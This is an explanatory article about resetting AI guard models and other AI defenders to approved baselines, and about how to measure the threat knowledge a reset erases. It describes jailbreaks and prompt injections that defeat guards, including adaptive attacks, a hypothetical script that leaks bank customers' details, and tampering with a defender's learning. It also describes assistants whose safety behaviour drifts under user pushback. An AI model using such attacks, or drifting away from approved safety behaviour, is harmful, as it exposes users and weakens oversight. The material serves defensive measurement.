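# Losing learned threat knowledge when AI defenders are reset to a baseline

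## What an AI defender is and what a reset removes

An AI defender is an AI system used to detect, block or respond to attacks or misconduct by people, programs or other AIs. Companies place these systems in front of chatbots, on office computers and, increasingly, around AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line or an email account. Attackers change their methods, so a defender has to keep learning to stay useful. Its threat knowledge is what it has learned since its operators last approved it about what attacks look like and how to respond to them.

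Learning also changes a defender in unwanted ways. Its behaviour can drift, gradually or suddenly, away from what the operators approved, and an attacker who gains access to the learning process can steer it. Operators can undo both kinds of change with a reset, which replaces some or all of the defender's current state with a baseline, a saved version that they have checked. But the same state holds the defender's threat knowledge, so a reset also removes whatever it had learned in the replaced part.

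Few researchers have tested such resets directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of guard models, malware detectors, language-model agents and how neural networks in general keep old learning. A result about one of these may not hold for another.

### Three kinds of defender

A guard model reads the traffic between users and a chatbot and decides what to let through. The guard in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) is a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, in a production service. It labels each conversation black or white and adds a coarse category of harm and a justification. A surrounding system monitors live traffic for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into output its makers trained it to refuse) in forms new to the guard, and for kinds of harmful content the guard does not yet cover. A confirmed failure of either kind triggers an update, and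 the guard went through six rounds of updates. In every round, training started from the current version, which also served as a judge in the filtering step, so the sixth version carries the learning of the five before it. Resetting the guard to the previous version would remove one round of that learning, and resetting it to the original would remove all six.

Many guards do not learn after deployment. *DARWIN* (2026) lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and several others that developers train on fixed datasets and then leave unchanged. Resetting such a guard would remove no threat knowledge from its weights. The problem arises with guards that keep learning, such as the one *DARWIN* presents. Its developers train it continuously on attacks from a generator that also evolves, and it flagged an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks.

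A malware detector does a similar job for files. It scores how likely a program is to be harmful, using features such as the system functions the program calls or how it behaves on an isolated test machine. Malware authors rewrite their programs to score below the detection threshold, vendors collect the new samples and retrain the detector, and the authors rewrite again.

An agent that watches other agents has a less narrowly defined job. It might read a coding agent's commands as they happen and halt one that copies a password file to an outside server. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classifies control over agents' tools and memory, and continuous monitoring of running systems, as system-level guardrails, separate from prompt screening and the model's own safety training. A defender can also be built as an agent itself. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one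 that protects chat models by building its own knowledge base of attacks and refining it from feedback. It detected 93.9% of jailbreaks overall in tests with more than ten families of attack and three target models. Much of that defender's knowledge is stored in records that someone could copy, edit or delete without changing the model.

### Proposals for AIs that police other AIs

The idea of deliberately and frequently resetting an enforcer is older than any of these systems. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined police forces made of brain emulations, which are software copies of human minds. Every officer would be a copy of one saved state whose loyalties people had tested at length. A fresh copy would replace each officer after a short period of work, "preventing ideological drift". Shulman also proposed joint teams of this kind to inspect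 countries for treaty violations. The loss of knowledge is part of the appeal here, because a country could admit inspectors with less fear if regular resets kept them from carrying its secrets into a later attack. For jobs that need learning, Shulman suggested taking a new snapshot once the copy has learned what it needs, which moves the baseline forward.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the idea to AI systems that would serve an institution for millions of years. To do its work, such an AI has to learn facts and adjust its habits of thought, which the paper warns may shift its values. Frequent resets to a well-tested state leave less time for this to happen. But the paper acknowledges that "constantly resetting every system isn't compatible with acting competently in the world", and as a fallback it proposes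 having less experienced systems supervise the more experienced ones.

The same tension appears in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent enforcer of a few universal rules. Rogue actors may alter the rules if they are too easy to update, but making them too hard to update would keep a bad code in force. Yet the proposal also calls for any newly discovered way of destroying the universe to be passed to all the enforcers, so they can watch for it. All three are thought experiments about systems that do not exist, and they offer no data, but they clearly describe the design problem of keeping an AI's aims fixed while updating its knowledge of threats.

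### Where the state lives

What a reset removes depends on which part of the defender the operators restore. A defender built on a language model stores its state in up to five places.

| Place | What it holds | What a return to baseline removes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts; language ability, detection skill and the tendency to refuse, all mixed together | Everything the model has learned in its weights since the baseline, good or bad |
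| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that developers train while the main weights stay still | What the adapter added; the main model stays as it was |
| System prompt and rules | Written instructions, blocklists, thresholds | Every instruction or rule that staff have added since |
| Threat store | Attack records or defensive rules that the defender looks up during use | The records since the baseline; the model keeps its general skill but has fewer cases to compare |
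| Working context | The text in front of the model in the current session | The earlier steps of an attack still in progress |

These boundaries are less firm than they look in a table, especially for adapters. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods that merge low-rank updates, a common form of adapter, into the main weights. After a merge, the adapter can't be unloaded separately, so operators who want to remove what it learned may have to restore the whole model.

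A threat store is much easier to handle than knowledge learned in a model's weights. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that someone can delete a harmful document that a model retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that the model has learned in its weights. A store is also easy to lose, since a careless restore can empty it.

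Designers often speak of a value core, the parts of a defender that should stay fixed because they determine its aims and what it refuses to do. Nobody can locate such a part in a language model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a model learns to refuse harmful requests in the same weights that hold everything else, with "no firewall" between safety and capability. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from users' satisfaction. Users push back on refusals, many with legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations the assistant comes to refuse less, though nobody attacked it. A guard model that learned from complaints about false alarms could similarly come to flag fewer threats. Forethought leaves open whether future AIs might keep their goals cleanly separate from the rest of their thinking, and notes that humans, the only example of general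 intelligence so far, seem not to.

A "fixed value core" is therefore a design aim. In practice, operators can only freeze the whole weight file, which fixes the defender's detection skill along with its values. New threat knowledge then has to go into an adapter, a rule or a data store. Even with the weights frozen, the defender's behaviour can still vary, because it also depends on the model's input.

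### Stability, plasticity and catastrophic forgetting

Neural-network researchers encountered the underlying problem decades before anyone built a guard model. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the name "stability-plasticity dilemma" to his 1980 paper on how a brain can learn quickly without losing what it already knows. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, write that a recognition system has to be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, yet stable against irrelevant or endlessly repeated ones. The same applies to a guard model, which would soon be useless if it learned from every odd prompt or from none.

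Carpenter and Grossberg argued that a single learning system could not both keep old categories stable and form new ones. On its own, the part of their network that handles familiar events would either be too rigid to form new categories or keep recoding the old ones endlessly, so they added a second part that detects novelty. Keeping a stable model beside a changeable threat store divides the work in a loosely similar way. Grossberg adds that some forgetting is good, since an adult should not move with the motor settings of an infant's body. By the same reasoning, a defender gains little from rules about a loophole that engineers permanently closed two years ago.

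Catastrophic forgetting is the extreme case of plasticity, in which a network trained on something new sharply loses what it had learned before. The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen (1989), along with Ratcliff (1990), are usually credited with drawing attention to it. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts the best-known experiment. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and from 1+2 up to 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

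This happens because the network uses the same weights for both tasks. Learning the ones-sums moves the weights to a setting that gets those sums right. Training on the twos-sums then moves them to another setting, and nothing in ordinary training keeps that setting suitable for the first task. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small change to the weights ruins earlier learning. Shared weights also let a network generalise to cases it has never seen, so a designer cannot simply give them up.

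The addition network is a poor guide to how badly a modern guard would fare, because it was tiny and trained from scratch. French also reports work by McRae and Hetherington in which pre-training a network on samples from a regular domain eliminated catastrophic interference, and today's guards start from extensively pre-trained language models. The same mechanism still applies, since fine-tuning a guard on this month's attacks changes the weights it used to detect last month's.

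### Forgetting and erasure

The erasure caused by a reset differs from catastrophic forgetting, though people often call it that, and the two have different remedies. Catastrophic forgetting happens when new training overwrites old learning, whereas a reset discards the newest learning and restores the old state. A reset therefore reverses forgetting. If six months of updates have made a defender worse at handling the attacks it handled at launch, restoring the launch version fully recovers that ability but discards what the defender learned in those six months.

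A network that fails at a task it once learned often still has some of the knowledge, and a little retraining can bring it back. French describes work in which Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long networks took to relearn lost material. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often recover it very quickly, though later work showed that this does not always hold. Kim and colleagues tested language models that had learned five to fifteen tasks in a row, such as sorting news by topic or recognising what a bank customer wants. Judged by their answers, the models had often forgotten the early tasks badly. The researchers then froze the body of each generative model and retrained only the final layer, which turns internal representations into words. For models whose training had included replay (saved old examples mixed in with the new) or distillation (copying an older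 version's outputs), this closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. For models with plain sequential training, it closed about three quarters. None of these tasks involved an adversary, so the percentages are not forecasts for a guard model.

An erasure leaves no trace of the learning to build on. The restored weights are identical to those from before the learning took place, so relearning starts from the same point as the first time. It may go faster if someone kept the attack examples, but that speedup comes from the archive, not the model. Operators can counter forgetting by changing how they train, but to protect against erasure they have to save the knowledge beforehand, somewhere the reset does not reach.

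Restoring the baseline erases what the model recently learned about threats. If the team then trains the restored model heavily on recent attacks alone, it may also overwrite some of what made the baseline trustworthy.

### What the attacker keeps

A reset affects only the defender. The attacker keeps their notes, scripts and successful prompts, and attack software now accumulates these automatically. *DARWIN* describes tools that search for a working jailbreak by using the target model's responses as feedback, and one, AutoDAN-Turbo, that discovers reusable strategies. A strategy that beat the baseline once is likely to beat it again after a reset, because the target is the same model.

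In a hypothetical case, a bank runs a chat assistant behind a guard model, and its security team approves a baseline on 1 March. On 10 March an attacker finds that the guard lets through requests for other customers' details if they look like a half-finished table of test data. The attacker writes a script that gets through in 60 of 100 tries, an attack success rate of 60%. The team notices within days, files forty transcripts in the threat store and trains an adapter on them. By 20 March the rate is down to 3%.

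In April the guard starts blocking ordinary questions about mortgages. Nobody can find the cause, so the team restores the guard's weights, adapter, rules and store to their 1 March state. The mortgage questions go through again, but so do the attacker's tables of test data, at about the old rate of 60%, without any new idea from the attacker.

If the team had restored the weights and dropped the adapter but kept the store, the guard could still have compared new requests with the forty transcripts. Close copies of the trick would probably have failed, though a cleverly reworded one might have worked. But if a bad record in the store had caused the mortgage trouble, this reset would not have fixed it.

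Suppose instead that there was no reset, and in April the team trained the adapter on a wave of fake invoices without mixing in the March transcripts. The success rate of the old trick might rise to 35%. This would be forgetting, and a short round of training on the forty transcripts might well fix it. The attacker would see much the same thing in either case, an old script that works again. Rerunning old scripts once a week takes almost no effort, so an attacker could easily learn of the change before the bank does.

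## Measuring what a reset loses

The bank could have run the attacker's old script on the restored guard before putting it back into service. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change themselves as they work, lists rolling back a model among the operations that can weaken its safety, alongside fine-tuning and merging. A reset therefore needs the same testing as an update, which takes four steps:

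1. Save every attack with the date on which someone first saw it.
2. Run all the saved attacks on the current version and on the version that will replace it, and record the result for each attack.
3. Do the same with a large set of harmless cases.
4. Let an attacker who can adapt try to beat each version, with the same budget for both.

### Ordering the attacks by date

The dates of the test attacks matter because a reset returns the defender to a particular point in time. Attacks from before the baseline show whether the restored version works as it did when the operators approved it, and later attacks show what the reset erases. An undated collection mixes the two, so if it holds 900 old attacks and 100 new ones, a version that misses every new attack can still score 90%. The old attacks should still stay in the set because malware families persist and reappear (Amalapuram, Shresta and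 colleagues, *SEED*, 2026). Developers who update a guard model in rounds can likewise run each version on the attacks from every earlier round.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a dated test set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In the last month, a copy retrained weekly missed 0.3%, with both detectors set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless queries. Resetting the retrained copy to its first-month state that December would have let through about eighteen times as many jailbreaks. The gap could be wider in practice, since the researchers assumed attackers were not trying to evade the detector. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks also came from just 76 templates from a jailbreak-sharing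 website.

Labels need dates too, because analysts may only realise in June that a file from March was malware. A test that trains the March version on June's labels gives it knowledge nobody had at the time. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) shows how much this can inflate a detector's results. With final labels, its detector caught 92% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, but only 76% with the labels available at each date. It caught 80% when correct labels arrived four weeks after each file, and 84% when they arrived after one week.

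### Forgetting and flips

Continual-learning researchers usually measure forgetting as a fall in an average score. If Aₖ is the share of a given set of attacks that version k catches, then forgetting is

F = max(A₁, …, Aₖ₋₁) − Aₖ

The forgetting measure from continual learning can be applied here by subtracting the defender's current score on a set of attacks from the best score any earlier version achieved on the same attacks. The formula only compares scores, so it counts knowledge erased by a reset as well as knowledge lost through further training.

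An average does not show which attacks got through. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied image classifiers and used the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, define a rate for each over a set of N cases:

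NFR = (cases right before and wrong after) ÷ N

PFR = (cases wrong before and right after) ÷ N

The new version loses the negative flips and gains the positive ones, so Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ − NFR + PFR. If the previous version was the best so far, the maximum in the first formula is simply Aₖ₋₁, which gives

F = Aₖ₋₁ − Aₖ = NFR − PFR

Suppose a team has saved 1,000 attacks. The version in service before the reset catches 940 of them, and the reset version catches 700.

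| | Reset version catches | Reset version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 680 | 260 | 940 |
| Old version missed | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The negative flip rate is 26% and the positive flip rate 2%, so the net loss is 24 points. But 26% of the attacks have become usable again, and the 20 newly blocked ones do nothing to stop them. (If some earlier version had caught 960, forgetting would be 26 points, though the reset would have caused exactly the same flips.)

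The attacks' dates help explain the flips. The 20 positive flips are probably attacks that the baseline could handle but the defender forgot during later training, so most should date from before the baseline. Most of the 260 negative flips should be attacks newer than the baseline. Any older ones are worth checking, because either the baseline never caught them or the restore left something out, such as a blocklist.

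Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, calculate the negative flip rate differently. They divide by only the cases that the old version got right, which here gives 260/940, or 27.7%, so two teams could report different rates for identical results. They also found that a language model's low confidence before an update only partly explains which answers flip, so rerunning just the attacks that the old version was unsure about would miss some of the losses.

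Guards built on language models are also harder to measure because they may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran two versions of Meta's small Llama model on about 2,000 exam questions, ten times per question. The newer version's average was 1.6 points higher, but it reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. Comparing one run of each version would have missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the differences it found would have been noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would have been reliable enough. Conventional malware classifiers generally give a file the same score every time, so they need only one run.

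### What Ghiani and colleagues found in malware detectors

Ghiani and colleagues measured flips in Android malware detectors after ordinary updates, not resets. Their results show how much a detector can lose even when its developers try to preserve what it had already learned.

The researchers used three collections of apps. ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malware, and TESSERACT covers 2014 to 2018. They divided both into three-month periods and trained each detector on one period after another. After every update, they compared the new version with the previous one on test apps from the current period and all earlier periods. The third collection, AZ-Class, has 100 families of malware. For this collection, the detector classified apps by family and learned ten new families at a time.

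The four main detectors each paired one of two descriptions of an app with one of two classifiers. Drebin lists which of several thousand characteristics the app has, and APIGraph adds how the system functions the app calls relate to each other. The classifiers were a linear support vector machine, which separates malware from harmless apps with a flat boundary, and a neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers also tested a deeper network that reads the app's instructions in sequence.

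The study tested five training methods designed to prevent forgetting, including replay and elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. On ELSA with Drebin features, the small network's average performance on past and current apps stayed fairly high under all five, with F1 scores (which combine precision and detection rate) of 84–86%. But 1.5–3.5% of the malware was caught by one version of the network and missed by the next. Three of the five methods did slightly worse on this measure than training with no protection against forgetting, which gave 3.2%. The worst result among the four main detectors was 6.4%, for a linear classifier. Retraining the small network on all the old and new data lowered its rate to 1.2%, but vendors that receive hundreds of thousands of samples a day can't easily do this.

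To reduce the flips, Ghiani and colleagues added positive congruent training, a penalty that Yan and colleagues had devised for image classifiers. Training then minimises

classification error + λ × Σ w × ½ × (new output − old output)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and w is α + β for cases that the old version got right and α for the rest. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, as in the study, the penalty pulls the new version towards the old one everywhere, but half as hard again where the old one was right.

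This roughly halved the flips overall, and sometimes cut them by more. On ELSA, the flip rate fell from 3.5% to 1.8% for one method, from 3.4% to 1.2% for another, and from 6.4% to 1.9% for the linear classifier. The reductions on AZ-Class were smaller, for example from 9.8% to 7.4%.

The penalty often made the detectors catch less malware. The deeper network's flips fell from 7.1% to 3.4%, but its detection rate also fell, from 76% to 64%. Part of the drop in flips therefore came from having fewer detections that could be lost. That part is probably small, since flips as a share of detected malware still fell from roughly 9% to 5%.

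After a reset, the "old version" in this formula would be the one the operators just removed. If they removed it because they suspected tampering, training the restored model to copy the old version's outputs could bring back any behavior the tampering introduced.

### Harmless cases

A guard that blocked every message would catch all 1,000 attacks and have no negative flips. A team can easily produce a milder version of this by accident. Suppose the reset version catches only 700 attacks, and the team lowers the blocking threshold until it catches 900. If that raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 2%, a service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day will wrongly block 2,000 of them instead of 100. A test that included only attacks would show the improvement from 700 to 900 but not the increase in wrongly blocked conversations.

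Versions should therefore be compared at the same false positive rate, and the choice of rate affects the size of the gap between them. In the study by Piet and colleagues, when each detector could flag 1% of harmless queries, the frozen one caught 98.0% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.8%. At 0.1%, the figures were 95.8% and 99.7%, so the gap grew from 1.8 percentage points to 3.9.

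Harmless cases also need their own flip rates, because staff may have fixed false alarms since the baseline and a reset undoes those fixes. In the bank's case, the mortgage questions would be positive flips among the harmless cases, which is what the team wanted from the reset.

### Why saved attacks understate the loss

A set of saved attacks contains only the ones someone noticed and recorded. When the bank trained its adapter on forty transcripts, the guard probably also learned to stop many variations that nobody had written down. A reset erases that wider skill too, but the test can count at most forty flips.

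Saved attacks also stay the same whatever the defender does. An adaptive attacker, who reads each reply and revises the next attempt, can learn where a defence is weak, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

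*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. The highest attack success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The adaptive runs used 40 cases from a subset chosen for its vulnerability, which may have widened the gap.

Even without an adaptive attacker, a new kind of attack can expose a weakness that the saved attacks miss. Piet and colleagues' weekly retrained detector did very well on their dated set, but it caught only 10% of successful attacks from one automated method and 14% from another, neither of which was included in that set.

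These results each describe one version of a defence, but measuring what a reset loses requires comparing two. A strong enough attacker may beat both versions. If adaptive attacks succeed 90% of the time against the old version and 95% against the restored one, the reset made little difference to that attacker, even if the defence scores 24 points lower on the saved attacks. That drop would still matter for defending against the many people who only copy attacks they find online.

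For this reason the attacker has to start afresh against each version. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, define a measure of this kind for image classifiers:

RNFR = (cases where no attack beats the old version but some attack beats the new one) ÷ N

The attack that beats the new version may be one that nobody tried on the old version. In practice, "no attack" means that the tester didn't find one, so limited testing can make either version look safer than it is.

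Even thorough tests of the baseline when it was approved can't replace this step, because they used the attacks of that time. Results from the version now in service don't carry over to the restored one either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and that the next point release, Fable 5.1, lost most of the gain.

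### Attempts before success

Attack success rates often count a goal as reached if any of several attempts works, which can hide a large loss from a reset. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that when p is 1%, 90 attempts give the attacker about a 60% chance. The chance rises to 99% when p is 5%, and success is practically certain when p is 60%. A test that allowed 90 attempts would therefore hardly detect a reset that raised p from 5% to 60%, although the average number of attempts an attacker needs would fall from about 20 to fewer than two.

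Attackers learn from their failures, so real attempts are not independent and it is better to count them directly. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, did this for AI agents, trying up to ten attack strategies per harmful task and recording which one first succeeded. Their discovery curve shows the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded by the first strategy, the second and so on. The sum of the curve's values is higher when attacks succeed sooner. If attacks succeed on half the tasks within ten strategies, the sum is 5 when every success comes on the first strategy and 0.5 when every success comes on the tenth.

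*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of requests. It multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks tried and by the number of attempts made with each.

After a reset, all of these counts depend on what the attacker already has, so in a realistic test the attacker starts with the old scripts. Repeating the test with the threat store switched off shows how much of the protection comes from the store.

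### Time to recover

Two resets that cause the same initial loss can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how long recovery takes. Suppose the defender in the 1,000-attack example faces 50 attacks a day of the same mix. If a reset lowers its detection rate by 24 percentage points, it misses 12 more attacks each day. That adds up to 24 more missed attacks if the team restores the old rate after two days, and about 500 if the rate stays at the lower level for six weeks.

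In *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, Shaker and Hüllermeier time recovery in systems that learn from a stream of data whose pattern changes. They measure from when performance falls below 95% of its level on the old data to when it reaches 95% of what the system could achieve on the new data. They also record the largest relative drop in performance during that time. For a reset, the earlier detection rate can serve as the reference for both thresholds. That rate was 94% in the example, so recovery lasts until the defender again catches about 89% of attacks, and the largest relative drop is about a quarter.

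Recovery is sometimes better measured in samples than in days, since a defender that sees few attacks has little to learn from. Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak (2021) propose this measure in *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift*. *NOMAD* (2025) describes a system that chooses which of several models should handle each event, and tests it on network intrusion data. When the system started with wrong estimates of how common each kind of event was, it regained its normal speed and quality within 200–700 events. It only had to correct those estimates, so a defender that has to relearn attacks could take much longer.

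The team also has to keep some saved attacks out of the retraining. If it trains the restored defender on all 1,000, the detection rate on those attacks may recover within hours, while slightly altered versions still get through.

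## Deciding what to reset and how often

Once a team has measured how many attacks a reset lets through and how long recovery takes, it can weigh that loss against the harm of not resetting the defender. It then has to choose which parts to reset and how often. Operators of ordinary servers have faced the same choices since the 1990s and have tested their answers far more thoroughly than anyone has for AI defenders.

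### Three reset policies

A team can reset everything on a schedule, restoring the weights, adapter, rules and threat store every few weeks whether or not anything looks wrong. The main advantage is that this fixes problems nobody has noticed, including tampering that escaped every check, provided the baseline is clean. The policy suits a defender whose attackers change slowly, because the defender has little to relearn. It also suits cases like Shulman's treaty inspectors, where losing knowledge is part of the purpose.

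Another policy is to monitor the defender and correct its faults one at a time, never resetting it. A correction might mean deleting a bad record or retraining on cases the defender got wrong. The defender keeps all its threat knowledge and avoids the weak period that follows a reset. This works best when drift is slow and easy to see, but the corrections also have to be made in time.

In February 1991, a conventional air-defence system, the Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an incoming Scud missile. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, a software fault made the system's tracking less accurate the longer it ran, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours. GAO also reports that two weeks before the attack, Army officials had received Israeli data showing some loss of accuracy after eight hours. They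 modified the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A restart in the meantime would have cleared the accumulated error and sacrificed very little, since the Patriot had no threat knowledge to lose.

In a partial reset, the team restores the parts that carry the defender's values but keeps its threat knowledge, to get the benefits of both policies. With a language model, this usually means restoring the whole weight file and the system prompt while keeping the threat store. Restoring only some of the weights is possible, but harder to check. A partial reset works best when most of the threat knowledge is in the store and the store is clean.

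### How server operators use resets

*Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) describes shutting a program down in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean state. It suggests doing this to servers periodically, when they are least busy. Programs that run for a long time degrade through leaked memory, unreleased file locks and accumulated rounding errors, among other causes that Castelli (2001) lists. A planned restart is less disruptive than a crash, but the software is usually unavailable or slower while it restarts, as Garg, Telek and colleagues (1997) point out in *On the analysis of software rejuvenation policies*.

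Rejuvenation deals with accidents. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, extended regular restarts to servers that an attacker may secretly control. Their service runs on several copies, or replicas, which all process the same requests, and a user accepts an answer only when enough replicas agree on it. With four replicas, the service stays correct even if one of them misbehaves in any way at all. A compromised replica may look perfectly healthy, so each one recovers on a timer, without waiting for anyone to detect a fault:

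1. A hardware timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small program in read-only memory.
2. That program saves the replica's data to disk and reboots the machine from a read-only copy of its software.
3. The replica replaces its old communication keys, so an attacker who stole them can't impersonate it or its users.
4. The replica checks its saved data against the other replicas and fetches correct copies of anything corrupt or out of date.

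A partial reset can restore the software and keep the data. Keeping the data matters because most recovering replicas are healthy, and wiping a healthy one would create a fault. Checking the data can take longer than the restart. In tests with simulated 30-second reboots, recovery took up to 43 seconds with a 205-megabyte file system and up to 144 seconds with a one-gigabyte file system. Checking and fetching data accounted for 107 of those 144 seconds.

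Frequent recovery also means that an attacker has to control two of the four replicas at once to break the guarantee, rather than compromise two at any point in the system's life. The attacker has to do this within a period that Castro and Liskov reduced to between 1.5 and 10.5 minutes, depending on the size of the data and the speed of the reboot.

A defender's weights correspond roughly to the software here, and its threat store to the data. Comparing replicas only shows whether someone has altered one copy, so it will miss a false record that an attacker gets accepted through the normal learning process, because every copy of the store will contain it. *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) notes that attackers on ordinary web servers may likewise modify permanent storage so that their access outlasts a reboot.

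### Restoring the same weakness

A reset can remove an attacker from a system without fixing the vulnerability they used to get in, and at the bank, the reset reopened one. Identical copies make this worse because one attack works on all of them.

In *Proactive Obfuscation*, Roeder and Schneider restarted each server with a freshly altered version of its program. The automatic changes to the code don't affect what the program does, but they make the versions less likely to share vulnerabilities. Roeder and Schneider built a firewall and a storage service this way and found that it added little to the overhead of managing the replicated servers.

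In *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, Platania, Obenshain and colleagues did something similar with a compiler that takes a new random number at each reset. The compiler uses it to insert instructions that do nothing, swap others for equivalents and shuffle how the program arranges its memory. An attack that depends on finding a particular piece of code at a particular address will probably fail on the next version. The attacker can work out the new layout, but has only until the next reset to do it. For that reason, Castro and Liskov thought that even fairly weak ways of disguising the code could be very effective when combined with regular recovery.

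The method doesn't directly apply to a guard model. Platania and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect against flaws in what a program is designed to do, such as accepting database commands typed into a web form. A jailbreak is closer to that kind of flaw, because it exploits what the guard has learned to recognise. Rearranging the weights without changing the guard's answers would leave every jailbreak working.

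Varying a guard is useful only if the copies make different decisions. A team could approve several baselines, trained from different starting models or on different samples of data, and pick one at random at each reset. Each baseline would need its own checks, and some attacks would still work against all of them. The server studies didn't test learned models, so they can't show how much this would help.

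When the team knows which weakness the attacker used, it can do better than random variation, as the bank could have with its forty transcripts. Castro and Liskov also suggest limiting what a replica will do after its data turns out to be corrupt. Similarly, the bank could have refused all requests containing half-finished tables until the guard had relearned to recognize the trick, though this would have inconvenienced a few software testers.

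### An illustrative interval model

Researchers who study software rejuvenation, such as Dohi in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, often look for the schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time. A much simpler version works for an AI defender. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose each reset costs L extra successful attacks while the defender relearns. Harm from drift is zero just after a reset and then grows steadily, so that t days later drift lets through dt extra attacks a day. Over an interval of T days, this adds up to dT²/2. Adding L and dividing by T gives the average daily cost:

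C = L/T + dT/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of each reset over more days but gives drift more time to grow. The slope of C is −L/T² + d/2, which is zero at the best interval:

T = √(2L/d)

The two parts of the cost are then equal, and together they come to √(2Ld).

If L is 20, close to the 24 extra missed attacks in the earlier example of a two-day recovery, and d is 0.1, the best interval is 20 days, which results in 2 successful attacks a day. If saved threat knowledge cuts L to 5, the best interval is 10 days, which results in 1 successful attack a day.

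| Days between resets | Daily cost without saved knowledge (L = 20) | Daily cost with saved knowledge (L = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 2.50 | 2.13 |

Keeping threat knowledge therefore makes frequent resets practical. A team that resets every five days, so that no hidden tampering lasts longer than that, suffers 4.25 attacks a day without saved knowledge and 1.25 with it. Most of the benefit comes even if the team doesn't change its schedule. With resets every 20 days, saved knowledge reduces attacks from 2 a day to 1.25, and moving to resets every 10 days prevents only another 0.25 a day.

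The estimates of L and d can be rough, because the total harm changes slowly near the best interval. Resetting twice or half as often as the ideal increases it by only 25%. But both kinds of harm have to be measured in the same unit. If drift mostly causes false alarms, as it did at the bank, the team has to decide how many blocked mortgage questions are as bad as one successful attack.

The model also gives a rough test of the other policies. Monitoring and correcting beats a full scheduled reset if it keeps the average harm from drift, plus any harm from the corrections, below 2 attacks a day. To beat resets that keep threat knowledge, it has to keep that total below 1. The figure of 1 assumes that the stored knowledge is clean. A single bad record that survives every reset and lets through one attack a day would raise the average harm under those resets to 2.

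### Old baselines and sudden drift

The model treats L as fixed, but a baseline becomes more outdated every month, as Piet and colleagues' frozen detector did. A guard that keeps returning to the same baseline therefore has more to relearn each time. If L rises from 20 to 80, the best interval doubles to 40 days and the daily cost doubles to 4. Approving a newer baseline lowers L again, but it may also make unnoticed drift permanent.

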